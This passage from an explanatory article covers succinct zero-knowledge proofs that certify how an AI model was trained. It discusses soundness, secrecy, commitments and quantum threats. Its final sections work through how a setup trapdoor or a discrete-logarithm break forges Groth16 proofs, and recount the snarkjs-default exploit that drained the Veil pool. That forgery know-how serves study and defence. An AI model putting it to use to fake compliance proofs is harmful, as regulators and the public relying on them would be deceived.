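# Soundness and zero-knowledge of succinct proofs about AI training under quantum attack

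## What a proof about AI training says and what it is built from

A proof of training is a cryptographic certificate about how a developer made an AI model. Anyone can check it without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the training data. Cryptographers build these certificates out of zero-knowledge proofs. The shortest ones rely on the difficulty of a problem about elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, which would break some of the certificate's guarantees but not others.

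Suppose a company adapts a language model for hospitals, and every training example must come from a dataset that the regulator has approved. To show that it complied, the company could hand over the weights, patient records and logs and let the regulator repeat the run, but this would put its most valuable and sensitive data on somebody else's computers. It could instead sign a declaration, which the regulator would have to take on trust. With a proof of training, the company publishes short fingerprints, or digests, of the model and the dataset, plus a proof that running the agreed procedure on data matching the dataset's fingerprint produces weights matching the model's. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a scheme. The regulator receives a few digests, some budgets and confirmation that the run satisfied the policy, while the training examples and intermediate calculations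 stay with the developer.

The conflict in this example also arises in practice. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires more transparency and auditability from companies that want to keep their models and data private. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes the same conflict between meeting legal requirements and keeping the audited assets private.

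The stakes are higher between rival states. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, and that arms-control inspectors have historically had to avoid leaking secrets that matter for security. The rules they consider include regular tests of powerful models for dangerous capabilities, halts when the risk becomes unmanageable, and limits on training with weapons data. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine a limit on the computing power used in one training run in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and judge that the vast majority of the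 verification methods they review need years of research before they can be used.

A succinct proof can be only part of verifying AI training, because it covers only training that somebody has declared. A state that trains a second model in a secret data centre has no reason to prove anything about it. Baker and colleagues treat finding such centres as a separate task, and the six layers of verification they propose rely on chips, monitoring devices and people.

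### Statement and witness

The statement is the public claim, and the witness is the secret information that makes it true. In the hospital case, the statement consists of the training procedure and the fingerprints, and the witness consists of the weights, the records and every intermediate result of the run. The company is the prover, and the regulator is the verifier. Formally, a relation is a set of pairs of matching statements and witnesses, and a statement is true if at least one witness matches it.

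Before proving anything, the prover has to write the training run as arithmetic. Suppose the model has a single weight w and predicts y from x by multiplying the two, w·x. Training starts at w = 3 with one example, x = 2 and y = 10. The prediction p is 6, which is too low by 4, and a step of gradient descent (the standard method of nudging weights to reduce the error) with step size 1/4 moves the weight to w′ = 5. Three equations capture the step:

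- p = w·x, here 6 = 3·2
- g = (p − y)·x, here −8 = (6 − 10)·2
- 4·(w − w′) = g, here 4·(3 − 5) = −8

The equations, the step size, and fingerprints of w, w′ and the example are public. Every number on the right of each line, apart from the 4, stays secret. The prover must convince the verifier that some numbers satisfy all three equations and match the fingerprints.

A real training run has the same form but far more equations. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the prover first rounds the model's floating-point numbers to fixed-point ones. The verifier gets assurance only about what the equations contain. If no equation ties the training examples to the approved dataset, even a flawless proof doesn't show that they came from it. Balan and colleagues note that the training procedure and the model's architecture are visible in the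 equations, so the proof doesn't keep these details secret for a company that regards them as trade secrets.

Such a proof can be about the training procedure or its result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes systems that prove every update step from audits that certify some property of the training or of the finished model, such as its score on inputs the auditor chooses. An audit of the finished model takes the same amount of work however long the training took, but a good score is no evidence about which data the model was trained on. For the hospital rule, the company needs a proof about the procedure.

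"Succinct" means that the proof's size and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation. The smallest proofs in common use consist of three points on an elliptic curve, which take up 192 bytes on BLS12-381, a popular curve for this purpose. Systems that researchers have run on large models tend to produce larger proofs. One produces under 200 kilobytes for a single pass of text through a 13-billion-parameter model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports checking times of less than half a second for its audits of a finished model. Proving takes much longer. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues report that proving one such step on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total,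 with the prover working layer by layer to fit it on one device.

A proof of this sort is usually called a SNARK, short for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message, which anyone can check later. The name does not imply secrecy. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, complain that people in the cryptocurrency world often write "ZK", for zero-knowledge, when they mean only that a proof is compact. Rejecting false claims and keeping secrets are separate properties, and each has to be established separately for a given proof system.

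### Commitments, curves and pairings

The fingerprints in the hospital case are commitments, short values that each fix a piece of secret data. A commitment should be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that its maker cannot later open it to different data. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the trainer commits to the weights before learning which texts the auditor will test them on. Without binding, the trainer could then replace the weights with ones tuned to those texts.

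One classic design, the Pedersen commitment, uses points on an elliptic curve. Here, a curve is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with all arithmetic modulo a prime, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Modulo 17, the point G = (5, 1) lies on this curve. Adding G to itself gives 2G = (6, 3). The first 18 multiples of G are all different points, and the nineteenth is the curve's version of zero. The multiples then repeat, so only the multiplier's remainder modulo 19 matters.

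Now fix a second public point, H = (0, 6). To commit to the secret weight 4, the developer picks a random number, say 6, and publishes

C = 4G + 6H = (13, 7).

To open the commitment later, the developer reveals 4 and 6, and anyone can redo the sum. Until then, C reveals nothing about the weight, because every possible weight has exactly one random number that gives the same point. For example, a weight of 9 with the random number 8 also gives (13, 7). Since the developer chose the random number uniformly, even an observer with unlimited computing power has no reason to prefer 4 to 9.

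Binding is more fragile because the second opening exists, and the developer must be unable to find it. In this toy example H equals 7G, so someone who knows the 7 can solve 9 + 7r = 8 modulo 19 to get r = 8. With only 19 multiples to try, anybody can find the 7. Real curves have around 2^255 points. Computing xG from x takes a few hundred doublings and additions, while recovering x from G and xG takes on the order of 2^128 steps by the best methods known for ordinary computers. Recovering x is called the elliptic-curve discrete-logarithm problem, and a Pedersen commitment is binding only as long as nobody can solve it.

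The same idea extends to a whole model. The developer assigns a separate public point to each weight, multiplies each point by its weight and adds up the results, so one point commits to millions of weights. The sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their secrets, which lets a verifier check additions without opening any of them. Training also involves many products like w·x, which can be checked with a pairing. A pairing is a function e that takes a point aG from one curve group and a point bP from a second and returns an element of a third group, with e(aG, bP) = e(G, P)^(ab). A verifier who holds aG, bP and cG can therefore test whether a times b equals c by comparing e(aG, bP) with e(cG, P), without learning any of the three numbers.

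Some commitments use hash functions instead of elliptic curves. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. To commit to a long table, the prover hashes the entries, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To open one entry out of 2^28 (about 268 million), the prover supplies the entry and 28 neighbouring hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. To make the commitment hiding, the prover mixes random bits into each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, if an entry is easy to guess, an observer can hash the guess and compare.

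### Three proof systems

The prover packs millions of equations into a few polynomials so that the verifier doesn't have to check them one by one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the field has 2^255 elements and d is a few million, a check at one unpredictable point is almost certain to expose a mismatch.

Groth16 was introduced in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Jens Groth, 2016). Someone first runs a setup, which picks five secret numbers and publishes curve points computed from them. The five numbers are the setup trapdoor, and whoever runs the setup is supposed to destroy them. The prover combines the published points, using the witness and two fresh random numbers, and sends three points, A, B and C. Roughly, A encodes the left-hand factors of all the multiplications, B encodes the right-hand factors, and C encodes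 what is needed to balance the equation the verifier checks. The verifier uses three pairings to check that, for the numbers hidden in the points, A times B equals a fixed constant plus a term computed from the statement plus a term from C. The setup is specific to one set of equations, so changing the training procedure requires a new setup.

Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019) introduced PLONK, which needs only one setup for all computations up to a chosen size. Many people can contribute to that setup, and it is secure as long as one of them is honest. PLONK relies on KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. The setup picks a secret number t and publishes the curve points G, tG, t²G and so on. A prover who does not know t can use these to compute f(t)G for any polynomial f of moderate degree, and that single point is the commitment to f. To show that f(X) = X² +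 1 takes the value 5 at X = 2, the prover divides f(X) − 5 by X − 2, which leaves no remainder, and sends a commitment to the quotient, X + 2. The verifier uses a pairing to test that f(t) − 5 = (t + 2)(t − 2). In the full system, the prover commits to polynomials that hold the witness, derives a random challenge by hashing the messages so far, and opens the polynomials at that point. The verifier then checks that each operation and the wiring between operations are correct there. The proof takes seven or nine curve points plus seven field elements, a little over half a kilobyte on BLS12-381, and the verifier computes two pairings.

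STARKs, or succinct transparent arguments of knowledge, use hash functions instead of elliptic curves; "transparent" means that the setup involves no secret. The prover lists the intermediate values of the computation, treats them as points on polynomials, and evaluates those polynomials at many more places than their degree requires. This is an error-correcting code, so even computations that differ in a single value produce extended tables that differ in a large share of positions. The prover sends the Merkle root of the extended table. The prover then hashes to get random challenges and repeatedly folds the table to half its length, sending a new root each time, until the table is small enough to send in full. The prover also opens a few dozen random positions. The verifier recomputes their hash paths and checks that the values obey the computation's equations and that each fold matches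 the one before. These paths commonly take up tens or hundreds of kilobytes.

### Shor's and Grover's algorithms

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves discrete logarithms efficiently. To find a secret x from Q = xG, a quantum computer computes aG + bQ for a huge number of pairs (a, b) at once, in a quantum superposition. Raising a by x and lowering b by 1 gives the same point again. In the toy curve above, Q = (13, 7) = 8G, so the point repeats whenever a goes up by 8 and b goes down by 1. A quantum Fourier transform, an operation that picks out such repeating patterns, lets the computer recover x. The work grows as a modest power of the number of digits in x, while ordinary methods need exponentially more.

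*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports a quantum attack on secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures, that uses 1,450 error-corrected qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time. It estimates that a superconducting machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits would finish in about 18 minutes. No such machine existed when the paper was written. Secp256k1 is not a pairing curve, and some pairing curves use larger numbers. Attacking those would take more qubits and gates, but the requirements would grow with the size of the numbers in the same way. Any machine or method that recovers x from xG, quantum or otherwise, is a discrete-logarithm break.

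To avoid helping attackers, Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof. The statement is that they have a circuit of a given size that correctly adds points on the curve for nine thousand random test inputs, and the witness is the circuit. They packaged the proof with Groth16, whose soundness depends on the hardness of the problem their circuits would help solve.

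Hash functions have no such repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to exploit. The general quantum attack on them is Grover's search, which finds one marked item among N in about √N steps. It reduces the work of finding an input that hashes to a given 256-bit value from about 2^256 attempts to about 2^128, which is still infeasible. The steps also have to run one after another, so adding machines helps less than in an ordinary search. Babbush and colleagues likewise regard Bitcoin mining, a race to find hashes of a certain form, as safe from Grover's algorithm. A designer can restore the original security margin against this kind of search by doubling the length of the hash.

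## Two separate promises: soundness and zero-knowledge

The regulator in the hospital case relies on soundness, and the company relies on zero-knowledge. In Groth's definitions, a proof system for a given set of equations consists of four algorithms:

- Setup produces public parameters σ and a trapdoor τ.
- Prove takes σ, a statement s and a witness w, and produces a proof π.
- Verify takes σ, s and π, and accepts or rejects.
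- Sim, the simulator, takes τ and s but no witness, and also produces a proof.

If w matches s, Verify always accepts the output of Prove. Cryptographers call this completeness. The other properties concern people who cheat or pry.

### Soundness and knowledge soundness

A cheating prover sees the public parameters first and then picks whichever false statement looks easiest to prove. Soundness means that for every efficient cheating algorithm A,

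Pr[ s is false and Verify(σ, s, π) accepts ] ≤ ε(λ),

where σ comes from Setup, and s and π come from A after it has seen σ. The number λ is the security parameter, roughly the number of bits of security the designer wants. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The bound ε has to be negligible, which means that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and every other such fraction. A common target is 2^−128. At that level, someone who makes a billion attempts a second for a century has a chance of about 2^−67 of getting a false statement through.

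This is too weak for proofs about committed data. The toy Pedersen commitment (13, 7), like any other Pedersen commitment, has an opening to every possible weight. So as long as any weight obeys the rule, the statement "some weight that obeys the rule opens this commitment" is true of every commitment, whatever the company actually trained. The regulator would learn nothing from a sound proof of it. Hash commitments have much the same problem, since a long file shares its 256-bit digest with a vast number of other files.

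Knowledge soundness gives the regulator the evidence it needs that the company knows such a weight. It requires that every efficient prover A have an efficient extractor, an algorithm that inspects A's entire memory, including its random choices, and tries to output a witness. The probability that Verify accepts A's proof but the extractor fails to output a valid witness must be negligible. If an algorithm can read the witness out of the prover's memory, we can reasonably say that the prover knew it. Because the commitment is binding, the company cannot find two openings, so the weight it knows is the only one it can reveal.

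### Zero-knowledge and the simulator

Zero-knowledge protects the prover. The definition compares a real proof, made with the witness, to a simulated one, made without it. The system is perfectly zero-knowledge if, for every true statement s with witness w and every algorithm A,

Pr[ A(σ, τ, Prove(σ, s, w)) = 1 ] = Pr[ A(σ, τ, Sim(τ, s)) = 1 ].

An output of 1 can stand for any yes-or-no conclusion a spy might draw, such as "the third weight is positive". The spy reaches that conclusion equally often whether the proof is real or simulated. Since the simulator never had the weights, the real proof cannot have helped. The definition puts no limit on A's running time, and A even receives the trapdoor.

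The simulator can produce acceptable proofs without a witness because it has a trapdoor. This doesn't contradict soundness, which only has to stop provers who lack the trapdoor. Groth (2017) explains why a simulator without such an advantage could exist only for easy problems. If we ran such a simulator on s and passed its output to Verify, Verify would accept when s is true, because the output resembles a real proof, and reject when s is false, because of soundness. This would quickly reveal whether s is true without a witness, so the problem would be too easy to need a sophisticated proof system.

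So the simulator must have something that ordinary provers lack. In Groth16, it has the setup trapdoor, which lets it pick two of the proof's three points at random and solve for the third. Anyone else who obtains the trapdoor can use the same algorithm to forge a proof of a false statement. For STARKs, the simulator chooses some of the hash function's outputs. It can do this only in the security argument, so there is no trapdoor for an attacker to find.

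### Perfect, statistical and computational guarantees

Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* compares three strengths of zero-knowledge. It is perfect if real and simulated proofs have exactly the same distribution. It is statistical if even an observer with unlimited computing power has only a negligible chance of telling them apart, and computational if this holds only for efficient observers.

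A small bias in how random numbers are drawn can make a perfect guarantee statistical. Suppose the developer needs a random number from 0 to 18 for the toy commitment, takes a random byte and keeps the remainder modulo 19. A byte has 256 possible values, and 256 = 13·19 + 9, so the remainders 0 to 8 each come from 14 values and the others from only 13. The commitment then leaks a tiny amount about the weight. Drawing 128 more random bits than necessary reduces the bias to about 2^−128. Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai (2005) likewise note in *Perfect Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for NP* that their protocols' perfect guarantees become statistical if the parties must generate their random numbers from a fixed number of coin flips.

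Soundness has the same grades. Statistical soundness holds against a prover with any amount of computing power, while computational soundness holds only against efficient provers. In strict usage, a system with statistical soundness is a "proof" and one with computational soundness is an "argument". Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, credit the notion of an argument to *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau, 1988). SNARKs and STARKs are arguments, as their full names indicate, although nearly everybody calls their output a proof.

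Quantum computers threaten only computational guarantees. Each of these depends on a problem that efficient algorithms are assumed to be unable to solve, and a quantum computer that could compute discrete logarithms would break one such assumption. Perfect and statistical guarantees already hold against every algorithm, including quantum ones.

Simulators for interactive protocols often "rewind" the verifier, meaning they run it, read its reply, return it to an earlier state and try again. Reading a quantum verifier's reply can permanently disturb its state, so the simulator may fail even if the protocol's assumptions hold against quantum attack. In *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited*, Lombardi, Ma and Spooner (2021) had to develop new rewinding methods to show that two classic protocols and some versions of a third stay zero-knowledge against quantum verifiers. Groth16 avoids this problem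 because its simulator sends one message and never rewinds.

### Why a commitment cannot be unconditionally binding and hiding

A designer would like both promises to hold against everyone, but commitments make this difficult. Let δ be the probability that an honest commitment C to 0 also has an opening to 1. A committer with unlimited computing power could find that second opening whenever it exists, so statistical binding requires δ to be negligible.

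An observer with the same unlimited power can take C, try every possible random number, and guess "1" if any of them opens C to 1. The guess is always "1" if C is a commitment to 1, but it is "1" only with probability δ if C is a commitment to 0. These probabilities differ by 1 − δ, and statistical hiding requires the difference to be at most some negligible ε. Then δ + ε must be at least 1, which is impossible because both are negligible.

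There are two sensible ways to live with this, and Brassard and colleagues worked out examples of each. The designer can let a second opening exist and make it infeasible to find, or allow only one opening and make it infeasible to read. (They also mention a way around the choice, which needs a group of participants with private channels between them, more than two thirds of them honest.)

The Pedersen commitment takes the first route. Brassard and colleagues describe a one-bit version of it, with powers modulo a prime in place of curve points. For the second route, they point out that any encryption scheme will do if it includes randomness and each ciphertext decrypts to only one message. ElGamal encryption is of this kind. To commit to the weight 4 with the random number 6, the developer publishes two points:

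6G = (16, 13) and 4G + 6H = (13, 7).

The second point is the old Pedersen commitment. The first is (16, 13), and only one multiplier from 0 to 18 turns G into that point, so the random number has to be 6. Subtracting 6H from the second point leaves 4G, so the weight has to be 4. The alternative opening to 9 fails here because it used the random number 8, and 8G is (13, 7).

Both schemes depend on nobody knowing that H = 7G. Suppose a quantum computer finds the 7. A dishonest developer can then open a Pedersen commitment to any value, though a spy still learns nothing from it. With ElGamal, the developer gains nothing because no second opening exists, but a spy can multiply the first point, (16, 13), by 7 to get 6H, then subtract that from the second point to get 4G. Weights rounded to a few digits have few possible values, so the spy can find the 4 by trying them all. Finding one discrete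 logarithm therefore breaks binding in every Pedersen commitment that uses this H, and hiding in every ElGamal commitment that uses it.

The same choice can depend on a single public value. Groth and colleagues use commitments of the form mG + rH in a group whose size is the product of two primes, p and q. If H generates only the subgroup of size q, multiplying the commitment by q removes the random term, and the result determines m. If H generates the whole group, the commitment hides m perfectly. They assume that no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of H apart. Replacing the first kind of H with the second changes the system from perfect soundness and computational zero-knowledge to computational soundness and perfect zero-knowledge, without changing any other step.

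### Why proofs face the same choice

A proof system can be built without commitments, so the argument above doesn't cover every case. The more general obstacle concerns NP, the class of problems for which anyone can check a proposed witness quickly. The hardest of these are NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for one would yield efficient methods for every problem in NP. Deciding whether a large system of equations over a finite field has a solution is NP-complete, and Groth16 takes any such system as input.

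Fortnow showed that NP-complete problems have no perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proofs, in the strict sense of "proof", unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. His argument considers the simulator's output on a false statement, which the definition of zero-knowledge does not constrain. If the simulator produces garbage or a conversation that the verifier rejects, this reveals that the statement is false. If it produces a convincing conversation, the simulated conversations must follow a very different distribution from real ones, because real conversations about false statements hardly ever convince the verifier. A sufficiently powerful party can demonstrate that difference.

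Fortnow illustrates this with two networks of dots and lines. The prover claims that they are the same network with the dots renamed. The prover sends a randomly renamed copy of the first network, the verifier picks 1 or 2, and the prover shows how to turn that network into the copy. A simulator can do this without knowing how the networks match, by picking the number first and renaming that network. If the networks are different, the simulated conversation still looks valid, but the copy now determines which number the simulator picked. The zero-knowledge proof of sameness can therefore be turned into a short interactive proof of difference, in which the verifier secretly picks a network and sends a renamed copy, and the prover has to say which network it came from. If the networks were the same, the prover could only guess.

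In the same way, a statistical zero-knowledge proof for an NP-complete problem would give short interactive proofs that a system of equations has no solution. Computer scientists don't expect such proofs to exist in general, because then the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of problem classes that starts with NP, would collapse to its second level. William Aiello and Johan Håstad soon showed that every problem with a statistical zero-knowledge proof also has short interactive proofs for its yes answers. Such problems therefore belong to a small class in which yes and no answers both have short interactive proofs. Pappu (2025), in *Certified-Everlasting Quantum NIZK Proofs*, cites evidence that letting the parties exchange quantum messages doesn't get around this limit.

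Relaxing either promise removes the obstacle. Fortnow's result assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and he notes that it doesn't apply to protocols whose prover is an ordinary computer that knows a witness. Arguments of this kind, which relax soundness, can be perfectly zero-knowledge for all of NP. For relaxed zero-knowledge, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in the 1980s that all of NP has statistically sound proofs with computational zero-knowledge.

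Perfect secrecy makes the soundness assumptions harder to justify. Cryptographers like assumptions that a referee could test with a game, for example by handing out a random point xG and seeing whether anyone can find x. In 2013 Rafael Pass showed a limit on the standard kind of security proof, which treats the attacker as a black box. If the cheater may choose the statement after seeing the parameters, such a proof cannot derive soundness from any assumption of this kind for a non-interactive argument with statistical zero-knowledge. Lu and Pappu, in *Notions of Quantum Reductions and Impossibility of Statistical NIZK*, extended this to quantum protocols and quantum security proofs, provided that the security proof makes only classical queries to the attacker. Groth instead proved his system sound against attackers who can add, pair and compare curve points but cannot recover x from xG,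 so his proof does not cover attackers who can compute discrete logarithms.

### Why a succinct proof can be only computationally sound

Short proofs narrow the choice further, because some false statements probably have proofs that Verify accepts. A 192-byte Groth16 proof has 1,536 bits. If no false statement had an acceptable proof, anyone could find out whether a statement was true by trying every 1,536-bit string to see whether Verify accepts one, without searching for the witness. That would take up to 2^1536 checks, which is hopeless in practice, but the limit would be the same for three equations as for three trillion. A direct search for a billion unknown 32-bit numbers, by comparison, would have to cover 2^32,000,000,000 possibilities. Hardly anyone expects that every hard search problem can be made this much smaller.

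False statements have many Groth16 proofs that the verifier would accept, and the simulator can produce them using the trapdoor. Soundness means only that nobody without the trapdoor can find one.

Goldreich and Håstad extended the idea to conversations between a prover and a verifier. They draw a tree of everything the two might say, averaging over the verifier's random choices at its turns and taking the best available move at the prover's turns. The value at the root is the highest chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. In a statistically sound system, this value is high for true statements and low for false ones, so computing it shows whether the statement is true. For a conversation of c bits, the computation takes time roughly 2 to the power of a constant times c. A conversation much shorter than the witness would therefore give a surprisingly fast way to solve NP-complete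 problems.

Their argument was weaker for verifiers who keep their random choices secret and may send long messages. With such verifiers, some hard problems have proofs in which the prover sends a single bit. One example is the test for different networks, where the prover answers only "first" or "second". In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) largely closed this gap for NP-complete problems. They showed that if the prover sends b bits, there are also short interactive proofs that a statement is false, and the work required grows exponentially only in b. For very small b, this leads to the same collapse as before. They conclude that provers for NP-complete problems cannot be expected to send much less than the witness.

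All of this applies only to statistical soundness. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that, given sufficiently strong hash functions, every problem in NP has an argument whose total length grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. STARKs descend from this work, and their soundness is also computational. A future algorithm could therefore in principle break the soundness of any succinct proof about AI training, although the designer can make the proof's secrecy unconditional.

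### The 1988 case for unconditional secrecy

Brassard and colleagues asked which party should have to rely on an unproved assumption, and their answer depended on when cheating can happen. They distinguish cheating while the protocol is running from cheating afterward, by going back over the transcript. If secrecy is only computational, a verifier who wants the prover's secret can store the messages and wait for an algorithm that extracts it, even a slow one. Brassard and colleagues write that a prover in this position could never take part with peace of mind.

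A cheating prover has no such luxury. Under perfectly hiding commitments, the prover has to find the second opening before answering the verifier's next challenge. Their example is an algorithm that factors large numbers in two weeks. It would ruin a protocol whose secrecy depends on factoring, including every conversation already on record. If only soundness depends on factoring, the algorithm is of no immediate consequence, because the verifier will not wait two weeks for an answer. In the hospital case, a patient's records stay sensitive for as long as the patient lives, while the company needs to be unable to cheat only for as long as the check lasts. (A published proof has no live challenge and no closing time, which complicates this.)

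Pappu gives the same reason for the usual preference for statistical zero-knowledge, but also gives a case against it. If the prover is a large corporation that might have its own ways to break an assumption, and the verifier is an average user, it could be wiser to rely on the verifier being too weak to break one. A leading AI developer facing a small regulator fits this description fairly well. But Pappu adds that the weak verifier could sell the data to a powerful rival.

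Quantum proofs allow a compromise. Pappu constructs statistically sound proofs that take the form of a quantum state. The verifier checks the state and returns it, and the prover tests whether the returned state is genuine. If it is, the secret stays safe from then on, even against unlimited computing power. This works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. It doesn't work for a proof stored as an ordinary file, because the verifier can keep a copy forever.

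Brassard and colleagues also suggest protecting the verifier by running the protocol twice, once with commitments based on factoring and once with commitments based on discrete logarithms, so that a cheating prover has to break both. That was good advice in 1988, but Shor's algorithm solves both problems, so this pair adds very little protection against a quantum computer.

They end by observing that even when soundness rests on an assumption, a successful run shows the verifier that the prover either has the witness or can break the assumption. If the assumption is that factoring is hard and the claim is that the prover can factor efficiently, the claim is true in either case, so the verifier doesn't need the assumption. The Groth16 proof that Babbush and colleagues published about their attack circuits comes close to this. Leaving aside leaked trapdoors and software bugs, anyone who suspects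 a forgery has to believe that somebody can already break the kind of elliptic curve the proof relies on, which would be more alarming than the circuits. The same reasoning doesn't protect a proof about hospital data, because a company that can compute discrete logarithms may still have trained on the wrong records.

On whether it is better to trust the prover or the verifier, they said, "We do not know, but it sure is nice to have the choice!" The table lists the possible combinations for general-purpose proof systems and who loses if the assumption fails.

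| | Zero-knowledge holds against anyone | Zero-knowledge is conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Soundness holds against anyone** | Not expected to exist for NP-complete problems. | A break exposes the witness, even behind old proofs. It harms the developer and the people in its data. Such proofs cannot be succinct. |
| **Soundness is conditional** | A break allows forged proofs. It harms the regulator and everyone who relies on the regulator's verdict. Groth16 belongs here. | A break can harm either side or both. An example is a Groth16 proof published together with ElGamal encryptions of the training data. |

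## How a discrete-logarithm break forges Groth16 and PLONK proofs

A company that knows the setup trapdoor can forge a Groth16 or PLONK proof with a few lines of algebra. The public parameters contain the trapdoor's secret numbers encoded as curve points. For example, they include δG, where δ is one of the secret numbers, and δ stays secret only as long as nobody can compute discrete logarithms on the curve.

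### The Groth16 check as an equation

Four of the five secret numbers in a Groth16 setup, α, β, γ and δ, appear in the verifier's check. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* gives the check in full:

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(I, γ) · e(C, δ)

Each letter here stands for a curve point. A, B and C make up the proof, and I encodes the public statement. The verifier computes I by multiplying each public value by its own published point and adding the results to a fixed point. In a proof of training, the public values include the fingerprints of the weights and the dataset.

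A pairing multiplies the numbers behind two points, and multiplying pairings together adds up those products. So the check passes exactly when the numbers behind the points satisfy

AB = αβ + γI + δC.

*Bionetta* (2025), a system for proving machine-learning computations, describes how an honest prover satisfies this equation. A is the sum of α, terms from the witness and a random multiple of δ, and B has the same form with β in place of α. Their product contains αβ and many other terms, and C must account for the other terms that the statement does not cover. The prover builds C mostly from published points that the setup has already divided by δ. These points cover the witness's share of the product, plus a correction that the prover can compute only if the witness satisfies every equation, so a prover without a valid witness cannot build C this way.

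Someone who knows α, β, γ and δ can pick A and B at random and solve for C:

C = (AB − αβ − γI) / δ

Suppose, working modulo 101, that α = 5, β = 7, γ = 3 and δ = 11, that the statement gives I = 20, and that the forger picks A = 12 and B = 30. Then AB − αβ − γI = 360 − 35 − 60 = 265 ≡ 63. The forger divides this by δ = 11 to get C. Dividing by 11 means multiplying by 46, because 11·46 = 506 ≡ 1, so C ≡ 63·46 = 2,898 ≡ 70. The verifier compares AB = 360 with αβ + γI + δC = 35 + 60 + 770 = 865. Both are 57 modulo 101, so the proof passes.

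This calculation used no weights or data, and it works equally well for a false statement, which only changes the value of I. With I = 21, the same steps give C = 33. Groth's simulator uses the same formula, so people who hold the trapdoor can forge proofs but cannot break the secrecy of honest ones, as *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) notes of its own Groth16 setup.

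On a real curve, the forger may have only the point I and not its discrete logarithm, but can still compute C as G multiplied by (AB − αβ)/δ, minus I multiplied by γ/δ. A laptop can do this in milliseconds.

### A forgery that needs one number

The forger can manage with less than the whole trapdoor. The verification key lists α and β as points, so the forger can copy them and set A = α and B = β. AB and αβ then cancel, which leaves

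C = −(γ/δ)·I.

In the toy example, which works modulo 101, γ/δ = 3·46 = 138 ≡ 37, so C = −37·20 = −740 ≡ 68. The right-hand side of the check is 35 + 60 + 11·68 = 843 ≡ 35, which equals αβ.

An ordinary prover cannot do this because the forgery needs the statement's terms divided by δ. The setup publishes those terms divided by γ, and publishes only the witness's terms divided by δ. If γ equals δ, the published statement terms are the ones the forger needs, and C is −I.

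A thief exploited this in early 2026. The popular Groth16 proving tool snarkjs initially sets both γ and δ to 1, and developers are supposed to run a command that multiplies δ by a random number. Two cryptocurrency projects skipped that step. One was Veil, a pool where people deposited 0.1 ether and later withdrew it by proving they had made a deposit, without revealing which one. According to zkSecurity, the thief invented 29 withdrawals, copied α and β, set C to −I each time, and emptied the pool of 2.9 ether in a single transaction.

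The other project was Foom, a lottery. rekt.news' *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026) counts it as a loss of $2.26 million. zkSecurity puts the amount at about $1.4 million and says well-meaning hackers, one from its own team, took the money before a thief could. zkSecurity describes the two cases as the first known exploits of zero-knowledge circuits in live use.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of vulnerabilities in SNARKs, describes a flaw in the private cryptocurrency Zcash, which at the time used a pairing-based proof system other than Groth16 or PLONK. The system's setup produced extra points that no honest user needed. Anyone with one valid proof could use these points to turn it into a proof of any other statement, and so counterfeit coins, though nobody knows whether anyone did.

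The Veil thief didn't need a quantum computer because γ/δ was 1. After a proper setup, γ/δ is an unknown number of around 255 bits, and finding it is a single discrete-logarithm problem. The published points for γ and δ lie in the second curve group, where coordinates are twice as long on the usual curves and arithmetic takes more computation. If the setup used snarkjs, the attacker can work in the first group instead, because snarkjs leaves γ at 1 even in a proper setup and also publishes δG in that group. The attacker then only has to recover δ from δG.

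Veil's developers could have prevented the theft with one command. After a discrete-logarithm break, no choice of γ and δ is safe.

### Opening a KZG commitment to any value

In PLONK, the forger attacks the KZG commitments. Their trapdoor is a single number, τ (the t of the earlier opening example). When the prover claims that a committed polynomial f takes the value y at z, the opening is a point whose hidden number, W, has to satisfy

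f(τ) − y = W·(τ − z).

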